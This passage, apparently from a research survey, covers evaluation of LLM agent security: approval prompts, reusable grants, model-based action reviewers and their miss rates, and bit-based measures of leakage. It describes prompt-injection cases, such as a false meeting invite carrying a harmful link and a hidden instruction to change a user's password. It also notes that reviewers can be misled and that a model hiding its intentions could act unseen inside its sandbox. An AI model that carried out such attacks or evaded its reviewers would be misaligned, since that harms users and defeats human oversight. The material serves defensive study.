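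All these figures come from agents without security labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 15 of 21 commercial agents had runtime approval and none had user-facing trust labels. A label-based agent asks for approval less often and can give a reason for each request, so its users may pay more attention, but nobody has measured this yet.

### Reusable grants

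A reusable grant lets one answer cover later requests. Stored permissions cut GAAP's requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, but every stored yes also allows actions that nobody will review. Suppose a user has given a grant with probability g before a harmful action arises, and the grant covers a share s of harmful actions. The share that goes ahead without a prompt rises to:

new u = u + (1 − u) × g × s

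The highest user error rate in Hossain and colleagues' study was 0.55. If a policy asks users with that error rate about every harmful action, and none of them have given grants, the residual attack success is 0.55. If half of these users have clicked "always allow" and the grant covers 80% of harmful actions, u becomes 0.4 and the residual attack success rises to 0.73. If the grant covers only 10% of harmful actions, the residual attack success is 0.57. The grant's breadth therefore matters much more than whether the user gave one.

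A careless approval spreads in the same way. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who says yes without reading 30% of the time. In one of their scenarios, offering a reusable grant raised the attack's success rate from 0.30 to 0.70. But the grant helped a more attentive simulated approver, whose error rate fell from 0.20 to zero because the software enforced the limits of the original approval. An endorsement carries a similar risk because it removes prompts that could have caught a later mistake.

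In a study of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The paper's proposed system limits each such grant to a specific boundary, whereas the comparison system's button allowed unrestricted use of the tool. Participants used the limited version more, but each grant permitted less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Software that turns a run of approvals into a standing permission could therefore grant lasting access that the user never carefully considered.

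### Models as approvers

Coding-agent makers have begun to replace the human approver with a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and blocks those it considers dangerous. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the data that tools return, because that text could influence its decision. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's reviewer checks actions that need to leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted part of the computer.

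These reviewers remove nearly all of the human effort. In one sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 needed review, and each would have prompted the user under manual approval. Auto-review allowed 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Counting only human prompts would show a 240-fold reduction, but the software still made 720 approval decisions, each of which could be wrong.

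| Approver | Test | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| | Attacks written by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
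| | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

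A model's error rate also depends on how readily it refuses. The first stage of auto mode's classifier missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases on its own but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding a second, slower stage that re-examines whatever the first one flags reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At these rates, the two stages together would wrongly block three of 750 ordinary requests, while Hossain and colleagues' participants would refuse about 63. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to try again, which takes none of the user's time.

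Unlike the testers, auto mode did not get worse as sessions grew longer, so its m(n) was flat. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, so evaluators should measure two approvers together instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

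Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences in users or tasks could explain part of the gap.

A model's errors as an approver depend on what it can see, as a person's do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a model what changed. The software then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On 102 tasks where the harm lay in a program that the command ran, the rates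 were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. These are rates for whole tasks, so they already combine u, m and the agent's own caution. The method works only for effects that software can undo or hold back, which excludes an email that has already been sent.

Replacing Ana with a model therefore changes m without removing it, and leaves u unchanged. In the Codex sample, 9,280 actions ran inside the sandbox without review, and Trębacz and colleagues point out that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen. Their testing also found cases in which the reviewer could be misled, and they do not treat the reviewer as a guarantee. Fixed code enforces a label-based agent's policy check, so letting a model override a failed check is a real loss because it makes the final decision probabilistic again. Anthropic advises against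 replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Measuring errors in use

An organisation can measure m for its own staff. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject requests. They also suggest occasionally planting wrong but harmless requests, intercepting them before they take effect and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the records show people approving by reflex, the organisation would have to classify the agent as less supervised than its settings suggest.

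Planted requests measure the missing error rate directly, but slowly. Estimating m to within ten percentage points requires about 100 of them. If one prompt in 100 is a plant, reviewers must answer 10,000 prompts, which takes about 13,000 tasks at 0.75 prompts per task and over 110,000 at Prudentia's rate. Planting them more often is faster, but reviewers then learn to expect bad requests and catch more than they normally would. An evaluator can also save time by pooling results from many reviewers, provided they record how many prompts each person had answered before each plant, because a single average would hide the rise in m(n).

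## Comparing designs on prompts, utility and leakage together

An evaluator who has an error rate for approvers can put the measures described so far into one table, with a row for each agent design. The rows are comparable only if every design was tested on the same tasks under the same rules.

### The procedure

1. Choose one model, one set of tasks, labels and tool policies, and one step limit, and use them for every design.
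2. Run every design on every task without attacks, at least five times. A simulated person approves each request and stops the run when the agent keeps repeating a failed call.
3. Repeat those runs with every failed check blocked, to measure the work lost when nobody approves.
4. Run the designs under attack, once with the model as it is and once with a model that deliberately makes the attacker's calls.
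5. Apply a stated approver error rate to the prompts that the attacks cause.
6. Calculate the bits from the formats that the software enforces, and add them up for each task.

Step 4 uses a deliberately compromised model so that the model's own resistance to injection doesn't affect the result. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used this method on 609 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDojo.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
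|---|---|
| TCR@0 and TCR@∞ | Share of all tasks completed with no prompts, and with any number of prompts |
| Prompts per task | All prompts, including those on failed tasks, divided by the number of tasks attempted |
| Needless prompts | Prompts that the agent had no reason to issue, under a rule fixed before the runs |
| Bits released | Sum of log₂ N over everything an outsider can observe |
| Bits of influence | Sum of log₂ N over the untrusted values that affect consequential actions, with a separate total for actions that nobody reviewed |
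| Attack success | Share of attacks that succeed at the stated approver error rate |
| Tokens | All input and output, including quarantined and reviewing models |

The rule for which prompts count as needless must be written in advance, because almost any question can seem reasonable afterwards. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) specifies for each task, before any run, what only the user can supply. If the user lists some caterers and tells the agent to contact "whichever two look best", asking which two is needless. The paper counts a run as successful only if the agent reached the goal and caused none of the harms listed in advance for that task.

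Comparisons should report attack success at more than one approver error rate. Kodathala and colleagues treat their perfect simulated approver as an upper bound, because it compares each request with the correct answer, which no real person has. The error rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, 24.2% with their best display and 55.0% with their plainest, are a reasonable pair, though probably optimistic for everyday use.

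### One meeting request, three designs

Costa and colleagues describe a task that shows how these measures can disagree. Ana asks her agent to read her three latest emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, to create the calendar event. Suppose the policy allows the agent to create an event without a prompt only in a trusted context. Three designs can then do the job:

- **Design A** reads the emails, which makes its context untrusted, and asks Ana to approve the calendar call.
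- **Design B** asks Ana to endorse the emails, reads them, and creates the event without asking again.
- **Design C** has a quarantined model answer yes or no to whether there is a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the software passes them to the calendar tool without showing them to the planning model or to Ana.

Suppose an event can fall on any of 30 days, start at any of 16 times, include any selection of Ana's 20 contacts and have a description of up to 100 printable characters. Its contents can carry 4.9 + 4 + 20 + 657 ≈ 686 bits. Each email has 2,000 characters, so the three emails can carry about 39,400 bits. After reading them, the agent can make up to ten calls using twelve tools.

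| | A: approve the call | B: endorse the emails | C: typed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Influence on the decision | 1 bit | up to 36 bits | 1 bit |
| Influence on the arguments | 686 bits, which Ana sees | up to 39,400 bits, which she doesn't see as actions | 686 bits, which nobody sees |
| What a wrong yes permits | One call, if Ana wrongly approves it | Any calls the agent makes while it uses the emails, if Ana wrongly endorses them | One event with contents chosen by the sender, if the quarantined model is wrong |

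A and B need the same number of prompts, but B leaks far more. Ana's approval in A covers one event, whose date, guests and description she can read. Her endorsement in B covers whatever the emails lead the agent to do, such as changing a password. The figure of 1 bit for A holds if she would refuse anything except a calendar event. If she approved any call without reading it, the emails could lead the agent to call any one of twelve tools or none, which is 3.7 bits, but a further call would still need another prompt.

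Design C needs no prompt, and hidden instructions can't make its planning model do anything except create the event. But the sender controls the event's contents. A stranger could invite all 20 contacts to a false meeting with a harmful link in the description. This can happen even if the quarantined model makes no mistake, because the correct answer to "is there a meeting request?" is yes.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on what Ana delegated. *The LLMbda Calculus* discusses a similar case, in which a user tells an agent to pay the bill in a file. It argues that the user's instruction, rather than any property of the endorsement, justifies trusting the account number. By the same reasoning, Ana has accepted the sender's date and time, but it's hard to argue that she has also let a stranger choose the guest list.

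The designs also differ in what they could reveal to the guests. In A and B, the planning model may have other private data in its context, and some of it could end up in the event's description. In C, the quarantined model that writes the description has read only the three emails, so the description can't reveal anything else.

Attack success depends on the attack. The table uses Hossain and colleagues' two error rates and assumes that the agent always attempts what the attacker wants. Nobody has measured how often people wrongly endorse data, so the table uses the same rates for B.

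| Attack | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false meeting with a harmful link | 24–55% | 24–55% | 100% |
| A hidden instruction to change Ana's password | 24–55% | 24–55% | 0% |

Two variants of C improve on it. One shows Ana the finished event before creating it. This takes one prompt, as in A, and lowers the success rate of the false-meeting attack to 24–55%, while the password attack still fails. The other drops the free-text description and allows only one guest, which leaves 30 × 16 × 20 = 9,600 possible events, or 13.2 bits. The sender can still waste Ana's time but can't send anyone a link.

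### Five meetings instead of one

Now suppose one of the three emails requests five meetings. Design A needs five approvals, while B still needs one endorsement. Design C replaces the yes/no answer with a number from 0 to 5, which carries 2.6 bits. The table counts only influence on actions that nobody reviewed and adds the limits for the decision and the arguments.

| Design | Prompts, one meeting | Prompts, five meetings | Unreviewed influence, one meeting | Unreviewed influence, five meetings |
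|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 1 | 1 | 39,400 bits | 39,400 bits |
| C | 0 | 0 | 687 bits | 3,432 bits |
| C without free text | 0 | 0 | 14 bits | 69 bits |

There is no reason to choose B over A for one meeting, but with five, B saves four prompts, and someone who mainly wants fewer interruptions might prefer it. A benchmark of short tasks can't show this difference. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that an AgentDojo task takes only three steps on average, and that two other common benchmarks, InjecAgent and ASB, have only single-step tasks. *Beyond OAuth* does include longer tasks, with at least five tool calls in 26 of its benchmark cases.

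Approver error also affects A and B differently when there are five events. If all five meetings are false and Ana wrongly approves 24.2% of bad requests, she lets through an average of 1.2 in either design. With A, at least one gets through 75% of the time if her errors are independent. With B, all five get through 24.2% of the time and none otherwise.

### Dominance

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. We can reject a dominated design without deciding how much a prompt or a bit is worth. A dominates B on prompts and unreviewed influence with one meeting, but not with five, because B then needs fewer prompts. C dominates B on those two measures in both cases, but C never stops the false-meeting attack, so it no longer dominates B once the table includes that attack.

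Whether one design dominates another therefore depends on which measures the table includes. Xu and colleagues call their largest risk budget dominated because it helped the attacker without improving task completion. But it also slightly reduced the share of messages withheld and the share passed to a trusted service, so it is not dominated if either of those matters.

Another of their tests, on tasks that require evidence derived from private data, shows the same problem:

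| Method | Tasks completed | Forbidden information exposed | Passed to trusted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 86.5% | 58.4% | – |
| MNC-C | 68.4% | 4.2% | – |
| MNC-L | 64.1% | 2.9% | – |
| MNC-L with delegation | 80.4% | 1.6% | 41.6% |

The version of MNC with delegation beats the other two on both completion and exposure, but it sends about four in ten cases to a trusted service, which an organisation may not have.

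Similarly, one design may no longer dominate another once token use is included. With o3-mini, Prudentia has a lower HITL load and a higher completion rate than FIDES, but Kolluri and colleagues report that it uses three to five times as many tokens, depending on the suite.

### Fixing a limit or a budget

If no design dominates, an evaluator can set a limit on one measure and compare the designs that meet it on another. Suppose Ana's employer allows at most 20 bits of unreviewed influence per task. With one meeting, A and the version of C without free text both qualify, and C is the better choice because it needs no prompts. With five meetings, C's 69 bits exceed the limit, so only A qualifies, and it needs five prompts.

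Fixing the number of prompts instead can reverse the result. With a budget of one prompt, all the designs qualify for one meeting, and A has the least unreviewed influence. For five meetings, A exceeds the budget, and the version of C without free text is the best of the remaining designs. TCR@k already compares completion rates at a fixed number of prompts.

The evaluator should choose the limit before seeing the results, or the choice will tend to favour the design they prefer. *Answer-Only Disclosure* argues that a leakage budget should follow from the risk of inference that the user accepts. Choosing a budget for convenience can allow too much leakage. In the paper's test, a budget of 16 nats barely changed the quality of the answers, because two thirds of them used no more than that, but the entire secret contained less than 16 nats.

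The same method works on the MNC results. At a 5% exposure limit, all three versions qualify, and the one with delegation completes the most tasks. An organisation without a trusted service would choose MNC-C at that limit and MNC-L at a 3% limit.

### One weighted score

A weighted score multiplies each measure by a chosen weight and adds the results. Unlike dominance, it always produces a ranking, and someone who has to choose a design must make trade-offs among the measures anyway. Publishing the weights at least lets others see and dispute those trade-offs.

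Small changes to the weights can reverse the ranking. The table shows the three original designs' scores on the five-meeting task, with lower scores being better.

| Score | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts + unreviewed bits / 1,000 | 5.0 | 40.4 | 3.4 | C, A, B |
| Prompts + unreviewed bits / 500 | 5.0 | 79.8 | 6.9 | A, C, B |
| Prompts + 0.2 × log₂(1 + unreviewed bits) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 | C, B, A |

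Doubling the weight on bits moves A from second place to first. Taking the logarithm of the bits, which someone might do to keep B's 39,400 bits from dominating the score, moves A to last. None of the three formulas is obviously better than the others, because the harm from a leaked bit is not fixed.

A score works better if it uses losses that someone can estimate. Suppose every task contains one meeting request, and one request in 1,000 is false. At the speed and error rate measured with Hossain and colleagues' best display, A would take about 9.2 hours of Ana's time over 1,000 tasks and stop an average of 0.76 false meetings, or about 12 hours for each one stopped. A is worth using instead of C only if a false meeting does more damage than losing 12 hours of Ana's time. If one request in 100 is false, that threshold falls to 1.2 hours. Counting the real meetings that Ana would refuse by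 mistake would favour C further.

This calculation still depends on an attack rate that few organisations know, so evaluators should report the full table alongside the score. They can also report the weights at which the ranking changes, such as the 12 hours here, so that readers can judge whether their own weights are higher or lower.

### Run-to-run variation

Small differences between designs are often due to chance. With o3-mini, for example, the standard deviations over five runs give a 95% interval for the difference in HITL load that ranges from about 2 more prompts for Prudentia than for FIDES to 7 fewer. Because such an interval includes zero, a design that appears to dominate another may not actually do so.

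Repeating the runs measures how much the model varies on these tasks, but not how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. Measuring that requires treating each task, rather than each run, as the unit of analysis. *The LLMbda Calculus* does this for an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs (75%), with an interval of ±18.9 points. Treating the 48 runs as independent would have given about ±12 points.

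Such wide intervals make it hard to tell two designs apart. The paper reports that Randori's completion rate matches that of CaMeL without its policy checks "within confidence intervals", but intervals of around 20 points could also contain a large difference. Even the intervals for Randori, at 75%, and CaMeL with its checks on, at 37.5%, overlap, since Randori's extends down to 56% and CaMeL's up to 64%.

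Pairing the tasks helps, because both designs face the same easy and hard ones:

1. For each task, average the repeated runs of each design and subtract one average from the other.
2. Average these differences over all tasks.
3. Resample the tasks many times, with replacement, and use the spread of the resulting averages as the interval. This is a task bootstrap.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports an AgentDojo comparison over 24 tasks in which an access-control layer lowered completion by 13 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 25 points to no change. Only three tasks changed. The paper also uses a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the signs of the task differences and checks how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The test gave a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible when only three tasks change. At least six tasks have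 to change, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

The same method works for prompts per task. A bootstrap suits them well because a few tasks may cause most of the prompts. The limit in bits for a fixed format is the same in every run, but the number of releases varies, so the total bits for each task need a confidence interval too.

A result of zero successful attacks also needs a confidence interval. Randori resisted all 141 runs of the harder attacks with two of its three models, but those runs cover only 47 different pairs of tasks, so the true resistance rate could be as low as 92.4%. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, none of 48 attempts exposed the secret code to the cloud model except through the answer itself, and the upper limit on the true exposure rate is 6.1%.

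### Errors that mislead

Many mistakes in a comparison leave a visible sign in its table:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The designs used different models or policies | The plain agent's results differ between studies by more than chance |
| The count leaves out prompts on failed tasks | A low number of prompts appears beside a low TCR@∞ |
| Some tasks succeed when the agent does nothing | An agent that never acts has a TCR@0 above zero |
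| One endorsement counts the same as one approval | Prompts fall, but the number of consequential actions stays the same |
| All the tasks are short | Approving calls and endorsing data need the same number of prompts |
| The attacks could not have worked anyway | The undefended agent also has a low attack success rate |
| The approver never makes a mistake | Attack success is zero for every design, however often it asks |
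| The simulated user answers only a few questions | Many runs have exactly the maximum number of prompts |
| The bits cover only part of an action | A limit of a few bits appears beside a free-text argument |
| The evaluator dropped unfinished runs | The designs have different numbers of runs |

*What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) includes a check for tasks that succeed when the agent does nothing. Running such an agent takes almost no effort and shows how much of every design's TCR@0 comes from tasks that required no work. The paper also records whether the attacker's text reached the model. If it didn't, the run gives no evidence that the agent's defences work.

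Attacks that can't succeed may make up most of a benchmark. In the banking suite, *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that the attack can't succeed in 97 of the 144 pairs against agents that plan before they read untrusted data, because it needs tool calls that the agent's plan would never contain. Reporting the other 47 separately gives a much better test of the policy checks. In *Bounded Agents*, some attacks failed even with a compromised model and no defence, because the data the attacker wanted was not yet in the agent's context. When that paper compared its design with another, Progent, under matched conditions, both had an attack success rate of 0%, so they can be ranked only on the other measures.

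In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, the simulated user answers at most two rounds of questions in conversations and five in web errands. This limit is easy to miss, and it means that an agent that would have asked ten questions can't score worse than one that would have asked five.

Dropped runs can bias a comparison in either direction. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL under attack with GPT-5.2 and no policy checks, and reports completion results for 135 runs, compared with 432 for Randori. If the missing runs were harder than average, CaMeL's published completion rate of 71.1% is too high.

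### Prompts and bits in published work

A limited search of arXiv found no evaluation that reports both approval prompts and bits of leakage or influence for the same designs on the same tasks. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) lists what several evaluations measure, and its entries for AgentDojo, Task Shield, SPA, PAUTH and Progent include completion, attack success, interventions and the reuse of earlier results, but nothing in bits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval methods on user burden and security, but rates them in words such as "high" and "moderate". It finds that no method used in products combines a low burden with a high guarantee.

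*L3M* comes closest to measuring all three together. Its reviewing model first discusses each risky call with the agent, and a person decides only if they can't agree. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, they failed to agree on 2.4% of reviewed calls. Each review added about 2.6 model calls, and successful attempts used about 48 to 54 more model calls with review than without. This suggests about 20 reviews, and 0.4 to 0.5 decisions for a person, per successful attempt. Review also raised token use from 7.7 million to between 12.1 and 12.8 million, with no clear effect on task completion. No person took part in the tests, since the software answered every disagreement with a fixed yes or no. The paper's leakage meter is still only a design, so the tests don't measure leakage in bits.

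*The LLMbda Calculus* measures how endorsement affects utility and attack success, though Randori's own plan makes the endorsements without prompting anyone. Without endorsement, completed banking runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With endorsement, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The paper shows how to limit an endorsement to one of n fixed values, which should let through at most log₂ n bits, although it leaves the proof to future work. That limit would suit a yes/no answer or a category, but it would reject the account numbers that Randori needs to endorse.

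The missing table would not require a new benchmark. Kolluri and colleagues' logs should already record which calls each approval or endorsement permitted, and the tool descriptions determine how many values each argument can take. Calculating the total bits for the 97 AgentDojo tasks would mostly involve counting those calls and values.
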